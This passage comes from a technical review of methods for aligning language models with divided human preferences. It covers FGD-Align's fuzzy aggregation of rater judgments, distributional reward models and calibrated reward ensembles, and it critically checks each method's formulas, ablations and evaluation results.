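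The experiments used two groups, each defined by a formula rather than made up of real people, and compared the method with a version of max-min training at five sets of weights. With harmlessness and humour as the criteria, the method came closer to satisfying both groups at three of the five. With harmlessness and helpfulness, it came closer at four, but the second group's formula required only that neither average be negative, which the first group's formula already required. The results for this second pair match those for the first group alone to within 0.001, so they don't show how well the method handles groups that conflict.

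*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that sorts agents into clusters, so the groups don't have to be defined in advance. The method learns how each cluster weights a shared set of value scores, and trains a policy that can follow any cluster's weights. It was tested in two artificial environments on simulated agents designed to share the same value scores. Nurses who disagree about what is harmful would not share those scores, and neither would the two nurses whose averages pointed the wrong way.

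### Criteria a group should not control

Perhaps some criteria should not depend on a group's weights. In a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can compensate for any amount of harm. Tsoi and Dönmez trained policies on a safety dataset that includes adversarial prompts, and as the weight on helpfulness rose, the answers became more harmful on average. They warn that anyone who controls the weight can use it to get less safe output. Target profiles pose the same risk. One profile in Adams and colleagues' benchmark sets care, fairness and the other moral values to their lowest level, and the benchmark counts it as a success when the model picks the answer that fits this profile.

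Li and colleagues point out that upvotes may reflect local popularity rather than what is desirable, and that a model trained on them could reinforce stereotypes and echo chambers.

A developer can instead set a minimum that applies to every group and use the weights to choose among the answers that pass. A minimum of 3 for harmlessness rules out $A$. A group with weights of 70–30 in favour of helpfulness then gets $C$, which scores 4 against 3.4 for $B$. The minimum has to apply to each answer. Xiong and Singh's method applies it to the policy's average, but a policy that gives $A$ half the time and $B$ the other half averages 5 for harmlessness and would pass.

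The objection to a fixed minimum is that somebody has to choose it, and a developer could present a matter of taste as a matter of safety. Tsoi and Dönmez treat the choice of which trade-offs to offer as a question of governance and would leave that choice to the people affected. Those people may also disagree about how harmful an answer is, as the raters in DICES did. If two thirds of a group give an answer 6 for harmlessness, it passes with an average of 4 even though the other third give it 0, the worst possible score.

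## Fuzzy group decision-making as a remedy

A majority vote over several judgments of a pair of responses doesn't show who hesitated, who disagreed or which criteria conflicted. *FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that many pluralistic methods, including group-based reward models, lack a principled way to handle individual ambiguity, inconsistency within a group and conflict between criteria. Its method borrows from fuzzy group decision-making, a branch of decision theory for vague judgments such as "slightly better". It combines all the judgments of a pair into one number between 0 and 1, then uses that number as a soft label in DPO instead of picking a single winner.

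In the opening example, a user asks how to respond to a friend who shares a conspiracy theory. Answer $A$ recommends calmly explaining why the theory is wrong, and answer $B$ recommends showing empathy and asking questions. One rater is torn between the two answers, and others disagree about which is better. $A$ may be more truthful, while $B$ is less likely to start a quarrel.

### Verbal ratings become fuzzy numbers

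A fuzzy number describes a vague quantity by giving each exact value a degree of fit, which is not a probability. In a triangular fuzzy number $(l, m, u)$, the middle value $m$ fits fully, and the fit falls linearly to zero at $l$ and $u$. FGD-Align represents "$A$ is slightly better" as (0.6, 0.7, 0.8), so 0.7 fits fully, 0.65 has a fit of 0.5, and 0.85 doesn't fit at all.

| Judgment | Score of $A$ minus score of $B$, if raters score each answer | Fuzzy number |
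|---|---|---|
| $A$ is clearly better | 2 or more | (0.8, 0.9, 1.0) |
| $A$ is slightly better | 1 | (0.6, 0.7, 0.8) |
| Tie | 0 | (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) |
| $B$ is slightly better | −1 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.4) |
| $B$ is clearly better | −2 or less | (0.0, 0.1, 0.2) |

Similar numbers appear in other decision tools. *When LLM meets Fuzzy-TOPSIS for Personnel Selection through Automated Profile Analysis* (2026) uses them to rank job candidates and combines experts' opinions by averaging the lower, middle and upper values separately.

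The argument for fuzzy numbers is that a rater who says "slightly better" doesn't mean exactly 0.7. But FGD-Align gives every judgment the same width, 0.1 on each side, so a rater who is torn between two answers and one who is certain they are equally good both produce (0.4, 0.5, 0.6). The width could represent each rater's uncertainty if it came from repeated judgments or from asking raters how sure they were. Pan and colleagues leave richer fuzzy representations to future work.

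With equal widths, the outer values $l$ and $u$ also don't affect the result. Every later step takes weighted averages, with the same weights for $l$, $m$ and $u$, and the last step averages the three, which always gives the middle value. Replacing the triangles with the plain numbers 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would therefore produce the same soft label.

### Finding a consensus

For each criterion, FGD-Align first estimates a consensus that a few unusual raters can't shift much. It starts from the median judgment and computes each rater's squared distance $d_k$ from it. The typical spread of these distances is

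$$s = 1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}(d_1,\dots,d_K),$$

where the median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the $d_k$ from their own median. Each rater then gets the weight

$$w_k = \left(1-\Big(\frac{d_k}{4.685\,s}\Big)^2\right)^2 \ \text{ if } d_k \le 4.685\,s, \qquad w_k = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

The weighted average becomes the new consensus, and the procedure repeats until it settles.

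Suppose five raters' middle values are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. The median is 0.7, the squared distances are 0.04, 0, 0, 0.04 and 0.36, and their MAD is 0.04. The cutoff is 0.28, so the last rater gets zero weight and the others each get at least 0.96. The consensus is 0.7, while the plain average is 0.58.

The formula breaks down when more than half of the raters give exactly the same judgment, which will happen often with four or five raters and only five possible judgments. The MAD is then zero, and so is $s$, so the formula divides zero by zero for the majority and excludes everyone else. A program can avoid the division by setting a small minimum for $s$, but the consensus will still be the majority's judgment.

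### Ordered averaging and the lone dissenter

FGD-Align uses the consensus only to rank the raters, from closest to it to farthest. It then combines their judgments by ordered weighted averaging, which Ronald Yager introduced in 1988. This method attaches weights to positions in a sorted list instead of to particular people. If the list runs from high to low, putting all the weight on the first position gives the maximum, and putting it all on the middle position gives the median.

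The weights can also express a vague majority. Kacprzyk, Fedrizzi and Nurmi (1992), in *Fuzzy Linguistic Majorities in Group Decision Making and Consensus Reaching*, replaced the strict "more than half" with expressions such as "most" and "almost all". In FGD-Align, the corresponding function is an S-shaped curve, and the rater in position $k$ of $K$ gets the weight

$$Q\Big(\frac{k}{K}\Big) - Q\Big(\frac{k-1}{K}\Big), \qquad Q(r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r-\alpha)}}.$$

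Pan and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 10$. This $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve and has nothing to do with the penalty in DPO. (Their printed formula divides by $K$ twice, presumably by mistake, since the weights of five raters would then add up to only 0.04.)

With five raters, the weights are 0.041, 0.222, 0.462, 0.222 and 0.041. Suppose four raters say that $A$ is clearly better and one says that $B$ is. The consensus is 0.9, so the dissenter comes last, with about 4% of the weight instead of 20%. The weights add up to 0.987, and after rescaling them to add up to one, the combined judgment is

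$$0.959 \times 0.9 + 0.041 \times 0.1 = 0.87.$$

A plain average gives 0.74, and a unanimous panel would give 0.90. The dissenter has hardly any effect.

When the dissenters are all at the end of the ranking, their total weight depends only on what share of the panel they are. If everyone's preference is clear, the results are:

| Share of raters who prefer $B$ | Their weight in FGD-Align | Combined judgment | Plain average |
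|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 20% | 4.1% | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 7.0% | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 26.6% | 0.69 | 0.58 |

An even split is harder to handle. If two of four raters clearly prefer $A$ and two clearly prefer $B$, the median is 0.5 and all four are equally far from it. The MAD is zero again, but now the formula excludes everybody. Even if the program keeps 0.5 as the consensus, all the raters tie in the ranking, and the paper gives no rule for ties. Because the two middle positions carry 86% of the weight, an arbitrary sorting order can turn an evenly split panel into a strong preference. The combined judgment is 0.79 if both supporters of $A$ occupy those positions, 0.21 if both supporters of $B$ do, and 0.5 otherwise.

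The S-shaped curve also, oddly, gives the rater closest to the consensus as little weight as the one furthest away. The list is sorted by agreement, so one end holds the most typical raters. Giving little weight to both ends makes sense when a list runs from the highest judgment to the lowest, as in sports that drop the best and worst marks. The effect is harmless when most of the panel agree exactly, because it doesn't matter which of them comes first.

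Giving a lone dissenter less weight is reasonable if the dissent is a mistake. If all five raters prefer $A$ but each clicks the wrong button 10% of the time, a third of panels will split four to one. A label of 0.87 is then closer to the 0.90 that a careful panel would have produced. But errors are not the usual cause of disagreement in the data FGD-Align uses. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 75% of disagreements involved matters such as complexity, length or an ambiguous request. If one rater in five belongs to a community that firmly prefers the other answer, the same formula reduces that community's influence from 20% to 4%.

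### Weighting the criteria

The next step combines the criteria. Pan and colleagues give each criterion a weight proportional to how well raters agree on it, measured with quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_c = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}, \qquad \omega_c = \frac{\kappa_c + 10^{-8}}{\sum_{c'} (\kappa_{c'} + 10^{-8})}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, which falls with the square of the distance between two judgments, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from random raters.

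For the patient who asks about stopping her medicine, suppose raters split four to one for $A$ on helpfulness, with a combined judgment of 0.87, and three to two for $B$ on harmlessness, with a combined judgment of 0.31. If kappa is 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the final value is 0.73. With equal weights, it would be 0.59.

It makes sense to give unreliable measurements less weight. If raters can't agree on what "coherent" means, their coherence scores mostly add noise. But raters can also disagree about a criterion because they have different values, and the formula then gives that criterion less weight too. Raters in DICES agreed little about safety, so the formula could give harmlessness a small weight where a developer would want to be most careful. Agreement also doesn't measure importance, since raters may agree perfectly about which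 answer is longer even if length matters little.

Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than they would by chance, and adding $10^{-8}$ doesn't prevent negative weights. With kappas of 0.5 and −0.1, the weights would be 1.25 and −0.25, so a higher score on the second criterion would lower the overall score.

Combining the raters before the criteria also exposes the method to the Ostrogorski paradox. In the earlier example, where $A$ won each criterion by three votes to two although most nurses preferred $B$, clear judgments would produce a label of 0.69 for $A$ whatever the weights on the criteria.

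### The soft label in the loss

The final value $\mu$ becomes the target for training. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of $A$ relative to $B$, and let $\beta$ be the DPO penalty again. The loss for one pair is

$$-\mu \log \sigma(\beta h) - (1-\mu)\log \sigma(-\beta h).$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(\beta h) = \mu$. Ordinary DPO with a single winner corresponds to $\mu = 1$, and its loss keeps falling as $h$ grows. Here the loss has a minimum at a finite $h$ even for a unanimous panel, because $\mu$ never exceeds 0.9. At $\mu = 0.5$, training pulls the relative odds of the two answers towards their starting value.

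This is the same loss that ordinary DPO has on average when it trains on each rater's choice separately, except that $\mu$ replaces the group share. For the panel that splits four to one, training on each choice separately would set the target at 0.80, while FGD-Align sets it at 0.87. FGD-Align therefore keeps more of the disagreement than a majority vote does, but less than training on each choice separately.

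A soft label also doesn't make the policy give each answer in proportion to its support, because a small DPO penalty still amplifies the majority's lead.

### Results on Qwen2.5-7B

Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They tested it on 200 pairs from each dataset on which raters largely agreed and 200 on which they were divided. The comparison methods, which were DPO and its variants KTO, IPO and SimPO, all learned from majority votes. These are the results on MultiPref:

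| Method | Accuracy on clear pairs | Uncertainty score on disputed pairs | Separation of clear from disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.725 | 0.920 | 0.726 |
| DPO | 0.795 | 0.900 | 0.751 |
| KTO | 0.815 | 0.882 | 0.736 |
| IPO | 0.840 | 0.748 | 0.774 |
| SimPO | 0.895 | 0.597 | 0.746 |
| FGD-Align | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.812 |

Accuracy is the share of clear pairs on which the model favours the majority's answer. The uncertainty score is one minus the average distance between the model's predicted probability and 50%. Separation is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random disputed pair gets a prediction closer to 50% than a random clear pair. Random guessing would score 0.5.

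On HelpSteer2, FGD-Align reached an accuracy of 0.965 and a separation of 0.861, compared with 0.925 and 0.810 for DPO. It scored best on every measure in both datasets.

On MultiPref, FGD-Align got 21 more of the 200 test pairs right than DPO and one more than SimPO. The difference from DPO is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test pairs. SimPO achieved its accuracy by becoming very confident about all pairs, including disputed ones, and its uncertainty score fell from 0.904 after the first pass through the data to 0.588 after the fifth. FGD-Align's score was between 0.918 and 0.922 at both the start and end of training. FGD-Align has a real advantage over SimPO because it is accurate on clear pairs without becoming overconfident on disputed ones.

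### What the ablations show

In an ablation, a test of how much one part of a method contributes, Pan and colleagues replaced the triangular fuzzy numbers with their middle values. Accuracy on MultiPref fell from 0.900 to 0.855 and separation from 0.812 to 0.804. They conclude that the triangles capture uncertainty in the ratings. But with triangles of equal width, the two versions should produce identical soft labels, so the triangles can't explain the difference. Either the simpler version differed in some other way, or chance variation between training runs changed accuracy by nine pairs. If it was chance, the single-run comparisons elsewhere need wider margins of error, although the lead over DPO is more than twice as large as this drop in accuracy.

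Another ablation replaced the adaptive labels with the fixed ones of conservative DPO, which assumes that every label has the same chance of being wrong. With settings of 0.1 and 0.2, it reached accuracies of 0.740 and 0.710 and separations of about 0.55. These settings presumably mean targets of 0.9 and 0.8 for the majority's answer, since a literal $\mu$ of 0.1 would train the model towards the answer that most raters rejected. The accuracy of 0.710 is below the untrained model's 0.725, which is strange for mild smoothing and suggests that this baseline may not have trained properly.

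A third dataset gives some idea of which parts of the method matter. Pan and colleagues had four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rate the MultiPref pairs on several criteria. Training on these ratings gave the following results:

| How the ratings were combined | Loss | Accuracy | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | DPO | 0.785 | 0.541 |
| Copeland (counts pairwise wins) | DPO | 0.815 | 0.564 |
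| FGD-Align | DPO | 0.855 | 0.600 |
| FGD-Align | With soft labels | 0.900 | 0.649 |

The method of combining ratings accounts for 0.07 of the total gain in accuracy and the soft labels for another 0.045, so both may help, at least when the raters are language models. For a single pair, Copeland and a majority vote pick the same winner from the same votes, so the difference between them must come from ties, criteria, additional answers or chance. The language models also disagreed less than people do, and the researchers found only 115 disputed pairs for the test.

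Pan and colleagues do not test the robust consensus, the ordered weights or the criterion weights in separate ablations. They describe the HelpSteer2 data as ratings of helpfulness. With only that criterion, its weight is always one, so success on HelpSteer2 is not evidence for weighting criteria by agreement.

The most informative missing comparison is DPO with the share of the group's raters who prefer a response as the soft label. It would show whether the fuzzy procedure improves on counting the raters. A developer could run it on the same data with almost no extra work.

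### What counts as handling disagreement

The uncertainty score rewards a model for predicting 50% on every disputed pair, whatever the actual split. Suppose three of four raters prefer $A$. A model that predicts 75% scores 0.75, while one that predicts 50% scores the maximum of 1. The average loss on the raters' choices instead favors the 75% prediction, with a loss of 0.56 compared to 0.69.

Pan and colleagues chose this target deliberately, defining the task as favouring the right answer when people agree and avoiding strong preferences when they don't. This is defensible if disputed pairs are to be flagged and handled separately, since four raters give only a rough estimate of the true split. But a high score on this target doesn't show that the model has learned how many people prefer each answer. The untrained model scores 0.920 and FGD-Align 0.921, so the result shows at most that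 training preserved the model's tendency to avoid strong preferences on disputed pairs.

It is also unclear how the predicted probabilities relate to the soft labels. The DPO loss measures change from the starting model, so by that measure an untrained model gives every pair 50%, and its uncertainty score would be 1, not 0.920. The test must therefore use some other quantity, perhaps the likelihood of each answer on its own. In that case, the test measures a different probability from the one that a label of 0.87 sets a target for.

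The separation score is better evidence, because a model that always predicts 50% gets only 0.5. FGD-Align scores 0.812 and DPO scores 0.751. FGD-Align's score has a standard error of about 0.02 from the choice of test pairs, so its lead is probably real, but the size of the lead is uncertain. The lead may come from training with softer labels on disputed pairs, which could make the model less confident about similar pairs.

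However, the task seems easier here than in earlier work. In a similar test on the same two datasets, Zhang and colleagues' ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models, trained on majority votes, scored only 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than guessing. In FGD-Align's tests, even the untrained model scores 0.726 and 0.792. Differences in how pairs were selected or how probabilities were computed probably explain much of this gap. FGD-Align's baselines don't include the reward models that Zhang and colleagues built specifically to detect divided raters.

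Pan and colleagues also measured how varied the answers were on prompts that divide raters. In FGD-Align's answers, 44% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 29% for the untrained model, 23% for DPO and under 1% for SimPO, whose answers became nearly identical. But more varied wording doesn't mean more varied opinions, and Wu and Bodhwani count diversity as distributional pluralism only if the answers also match how often people hold each view.

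### A panel is not a community

In FGD-Align, a "group" is all the raters who judged a pair. The method uses no country, demographic label or cluster, and it trains one policy for everyone. Its "intra-group" step combines the raters' judgments on one criterion, and its "inter-group" step combines criteria. Pan and colleagues criticize group-based methods for ignoring inconsistency within groups, but their own method addresses disagreement within a panel, which may include several communities.

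The experiments also don't compare the method with a group-conditioned reward model, so they can't show whether a fuzzy consensus serves nurses and patients better than separate scores for each would. They don't measure how well the trained model serves people in a minority either, although the paper concludes that it preserves minority preferences better. Accuracy on clear pairs measures agreement with the majority, and the uncertainty score measures closeness to 50%.

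A developer could apply the same steps within each group, producing one soft label for nurses and another for patients. This would address the stated criticism much better, but it requires several nurses and several patients for every pair. MultiPref has four raters per pair, so most groups would have one member or none, which is too few to combine judgments.

Even with enough raters, the label would not distinguish between kinds of inconsistency, since an indifferent panel and one split evenly into firmly opposed camps can both produce 0.5. Pan and colleagues name the limited number and variety of human ratings as a weakness of their work, but more raters would not solve this problem unless some raters judged the same pair twice or the method kept the individual judgments.

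### Evidence since publication

No replication or extension of FGD-Align seems to have been published yet. Wu and Bodhwani list it as a method for aggregating preferences in their survey, which covers work up to October 2026, but they don't test it and leave it out of their table of methods with a clearly defined human population. A fuzzy framework by Such and colleagues (2026) combines quantitative and qualitative criteria to make decisions that respect human values, but it isn't a follow-up to FGD-Align. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles conflicting criteria differently, by measuring how far they diverge on each preference pair and using this to select the training data.

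The wider idea of training on soft labels has more support. In the gender-related experiments by Ali and colleagues, preserving raters' disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) compared the two kinds of label for finding arguments with an unstated part. Raters disagreed most on the implicit cases, and soft labels raised the share of these that the model found from 0.608 to 0.706. The two models also had different training objectives, so the labels may not explain the whole improvement.

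*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in several Arabic dialects, found that models trained on soft labels matched the raters better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones. The models also marked more comments as contested than the raters did, and their AUROC for identifying contested comments was only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than that of a simple model based on word frequencies. FGD-Align's high accuracy on clear pairs suggests that it may avoid doing worse when raters agree, perhaps because it stays close to the majority when only one rater dissents.

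## Modelling disagreement directly: distributions of rewards and individual rewards

A soft label reduces a panel's judgments to one number, and training on it produces one policy for everybody. To keep the disagreement, a developer can instead fit a distribution of rewards to the panel's split judgments, represent several views within each group, or learn a separate reward for each person.

### Why pooled choices produce a Borda ranking

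The case for a distribution starts from the theorem that ordinary training ranks answers by Borda count when the data omit something that affects raters' choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it for unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often. Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of choices that favour answer $a$ over answer $b$. At the scores that minimize the Bradley-Terry loss, its slope with respect to each score is zero, which means that

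$$\sum_b p(a,b) = \sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) + c\,r(a).$$

The last term comes from a small penalty on large scores. An answer's comparison with itself counts as one half on both sides. The left side is the Borda count of $a$ multiplied by the number of answers. The right side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda count always gets a higher score.

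This ranking agrees with people's average utility if hidden differences spread opinions about every answer in the same way, but it can fail to when some answers divide people more than others. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the answers are numbers between 0 and 1. An answer below 0.8 gives everyone a utility equal to the number itself, while an answer of 0.8 or more gives half the people twice that number and the other half nothing. Average utility therefore rises steadily up to 1. But the Borda count drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at the threshold and stays at or below 0.55 after it, so training favours answers just below 0.8, which everyone likes fairly well, even though answers above 0.8 have higher average utility.

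Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. Suppose three of five raters rank the answers $A, B, C$ and two rank them $B, C, A$. $B$ wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, $A$ wins 6 and $C$ wins 2, so $B$ gets the highest score. If the three raters who like $A$ best falsely claim to prefer $C$ to $B$, then $B$ wins only 4 comparisons and $A$ comes first.

### A range of scores for each answer

Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives each answer a distribution of scores. The spread represents hidden differences, such as who is judging, and doesn't vanish as the data grow. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer. When a rater prefers $A$ to $B$, the loss is

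$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores.

A developer can then use the statistic $r^2$ to estimate how much the hidden differences matter. It is the variance of the mean scores across answers, divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. With the mean-and-variance version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they mixed the two without giving the model the criterion used for each pair.

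They also tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one, and how often it agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary prompts. The cautious rule replaces an answer's mean score with its 1% quantile, the score that 99% of the distribution exceeds.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
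|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious rule | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, separate score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious rule | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the cautious rule, both DPL models favoured harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did. The improvement therefore comes from combining the spread with a rule that penalizes it. That rule makes sense for harm, but for other questions it favours bland answers. For example, an answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 has a 1% quantile of −0.33, which is lower than the −0.20 of an answer with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The developer has to decide how much weight to give the lowest rewards in the distribution.

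This experiment hid a difference between two criteria, so it doesn't show how well DPL detects differences between people. DPL also treats the scores of two answers as independent, so it can't show whether the people who love $A$ are the ones who hate $B$. If a group splits evenly over one pair, any spread of scores fits that result as long as the two answers have equal means, and only comparisons with other answers can narrow down the spread.

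### Rewards that vote in the right proportions

Pairwise calibration, which Halpern and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the link between answers by using several complete reward functions. Call them $r_1,\dots,r_k$, and give them weights $\alpha_j$ that add up to one. Each function votes for the answer it scores higher, so the share of the vote for $A$ is

$$\hat p(x,A,B) = \sum_{j=1}^k \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,A) > r_j(x,B)\big].$$

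The ensemble is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between this share and the real share of people who prefer $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p(x,A,B) - p(x,A,B))^2\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

The average covers prompts and pairs of answers drawn from the starting model. If nurses split 60 to 40 between a short and a detailed answer, an ensemble is perfectly calibrated when it gives weight 0.6 to a reward function that prefers the short answer and 0.4 to one that prefers the detailed answer. An ensemble can also represent a majority cycle, which no single reward function can. For example, three equally weighted functions that rank the answers $A,B,C$, $B,C,A$ and $C,A,B$ reproduce the two-thirds majorities for $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$, and $C$ over $A$.

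A small ensemble is enough for any population, provided that each person's choices follow some fixed reward function. If we pick $k$ people at random and give each person's reward function a weight of $1/k$, the number of votes for $A$ follows a binomial distribution, so the expected squared error on a pair is $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. At least one choice of $k$ people must do as well as the average. Twenty-five reward functions can therefore achieve $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a typical error of 10 percentage points, however many people there are. For eight functions, the guaranteed typical error is about 18 points.

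This proves that a good small ensemble exists, but not that a developer can find it. Halpern and colleagues show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even when there is only one prompt and the developer knows every share exactly, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

They also prove that a calibrated ensemble needs few extreme members. A function's disagreement is the probability that it contradicts a random person on a random pair, and a function is an outlier if its disagreement exceeds $c$ times the lowest possible value plus $(c+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For $c \ge 2$, outliers have at most $1/(c-1)$ of the total weight, and removing them makes the calibration only moderately worse. But the theorem is not very informative for very divided populations. In MultiPref, on average 63% of a pair's raters choose the majority's answer, so no reward function can have a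 disagreement below 37%. At $c = 2$ the bound allows every function to be an outlier, and from about $c = 2.7$ no function can be an outlier because the threshold is above 100%.

### Building and testing the ensemble

In practice, Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time:

1. Train a reward model so that $\sigma(r(x,A)-r(x,B))$ is close to the observed share of raters who prefer $A$, using the squared error.
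2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's current vote share from the observed share.
3. Train another reward model, from the same starting checkpoint, to match these remaining errors.
4. Add it to the ensemble and recompute all the weights to minimize the squared error.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the ensemble reaches a set size or stops improving on validation data.

If the first model picks the nurses' short answer, the remaining error is $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$, which shifts the next model towards the detailed one. The method needs no information about who made the judgments, but it does need several judgments of each pair, and most preference data have only one.

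They trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from Llama 3 8B. For comparison, they calculated the lowest possible error of a single reward function that always picks one answer or the other. Ensembles of two to four models had lower error than this on held-out prompts from all four datasets, and the gains levelled off at around six models.

This baseline is easy to beat when people are very divided. If a share $p$ of raters choose the majority's answer, the single function's squared error is at least $(1-p)^2$. A predictor that says 50% for every pair has an error of $(p-\tfrac12)^2$, which equals $(1-p)^2 + (p-\tfrac34)$. The 50% prediction therefore has a lower average error whenever the average majority share is below 75%. Two equally weighted reward models that always contradict each other would produce this prediction.

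| Dataset | Source of the judgments | Average majority share | Error of the blanket 50% minus the baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 63% | −0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 74% | −0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | Ten reward models | 76% | +0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | People | 84% | +0.09 |

The result on the Reddit summaries is therefore good evidence that the ensemble learned which pairs divide people, but on MultiPref an ensemble could beat the baseline without learning anything. A harder test would compare the ensemble with a single reward model that is trained on the same shares and predicts each share as $\sigma$ of the score gap. This model can also match a 60-40 split exactly, although it can't reproduce every pattern over three or more answers.

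The reward models in each ensemble ranked new answers differently. For the question "Is the bible based upon facts?", the answers that five models ranked highest ranged from one sentence to a paragraph of background, but all were cautious and neutral. The ensemble may have captured differences in style more than in belief.

The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward function, so eight reward functions require eight rounds of policy training. A small penalty $\beta$, which turned a 60% share into 98% of the answers for a single policy, is harmless here because each policy is supposed to give the answer its reward function scores highest, and the weights $\alpha_j$ preserve the proportions. The developer still has to decide whether to show users all the answers, let them pick a policy, or draw one at random according to the weights.

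Pairwise calibration captures majority cycles and disagreement between members, but it also represents members' indecision as disagreement between them. Ten indifferent nurses produce the same shares as ten nurses split into two firm camps of five, so both groups can lead to the same two opposed rewards. Pair shares also don't determine full rankings, so when there are several answers, the share of reward functions that rank a given answer first may be wrong.

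*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* describes Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), which also looks for several solutions without group labels. The method treats conflicting preferences as separate objectives and selects a diverse set of solutions on the Pareto front.

### Simulated raters for data with one label

When each pair has only one human label, a developer can ask a language model how contested the choice is. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, had Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times. They turned the votes into a margin $m$, which is 1 if all ten agree and 0 if they split evenly, and trained an ordinary reward model with the loss

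$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big).$$

The margin raises the fitted score gap by $m$, so clear pairs get larger gaps than contested ones. But $m$ does not depend on which answer the simulated raters preferred. If all ten disagree with the human label, the loss still pushes the score of the human's choice up by an extra point.

On 106 test pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and people's estimated preferences rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On 44 pairs with one correct answer, it stayed at about 0.80. The gain is modest, and the estimated preferences are three annotators' guesses about how ten people would split. The result is still a single score, and ten samples from one language model may not vary the way ten people do.

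### Several views inside each group

A developer can also keep the groups but represent each one by several views. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, use this approach to predict how a country's population will answer a survey question. They don't build a reward model, but the predicted splits could serve as soft labels for one. The procedure needs population statistics but no survey answers for training:

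1. Start with age and gender, and let a language model add education, religion or ethnicity if they seem relevant to the question.
2. Form every combination of these attributes and multiply the population shares to get its weight. If half the population are women and 20% are over 65, women over 65 get a weight of 10%. Another prompt removes implausible combinations, and the remaining weights are rescaled.
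3. Have a language model write a typical persona for each group, and then several different perspectives that such people might have on the question.
4. Have a language model read each perspective and give every survey option a probability.
5. Average these probabilities within each group, with equal weights, and then across groups.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 28,763 pairs of a country and a question. They measured error by the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when the predicted and actual distributions match. With four language models, the error was 12.8 to 24.5% lower than for Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that uses one fine-tuned model per broad community.

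To test whether several perspectives per group help, they used individual respondents' survey records to reconstruct the real answers of about 79% of the groups. With only one perspective per group, the average error for these groups rose from 0.267 to 0.381, and the error for whole countries rose from 0.211 to 0.314. Both versions used the same demographic groups.

Part of this improvement may come from averaging alone. Wu and colleagues compute the option probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies the log-odds by ten. A perspective that leans 60 to 40 towards an option then gives it 98.3% of the probability. Using one such perspective makes a divided group look unanimous, but averaging several makes it look divided even if the perspectives are arbitrary. The demographic detail does seem to help, because results generally got worse when the researchers removed it but kept several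 perspectives. But a larger model that wrote more varied perspectives didn't improve the predictions.

The perspectives also come from a language model, and nobody asked members of the groups whether they hold these views or how common the views are. If the model writes three perspectives that favour short answers and one that favours detailed ones, the predicted share of nurses who prefer short answers is about 75%, whatever real nurses think. Wu and Bodhwani point out that with equal weights, the prediction also depends on how the views are divided up, because a view that appears as two perspectives counts twice. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the views may reproduce stereotypes, and advise against using the method in place of surveys.

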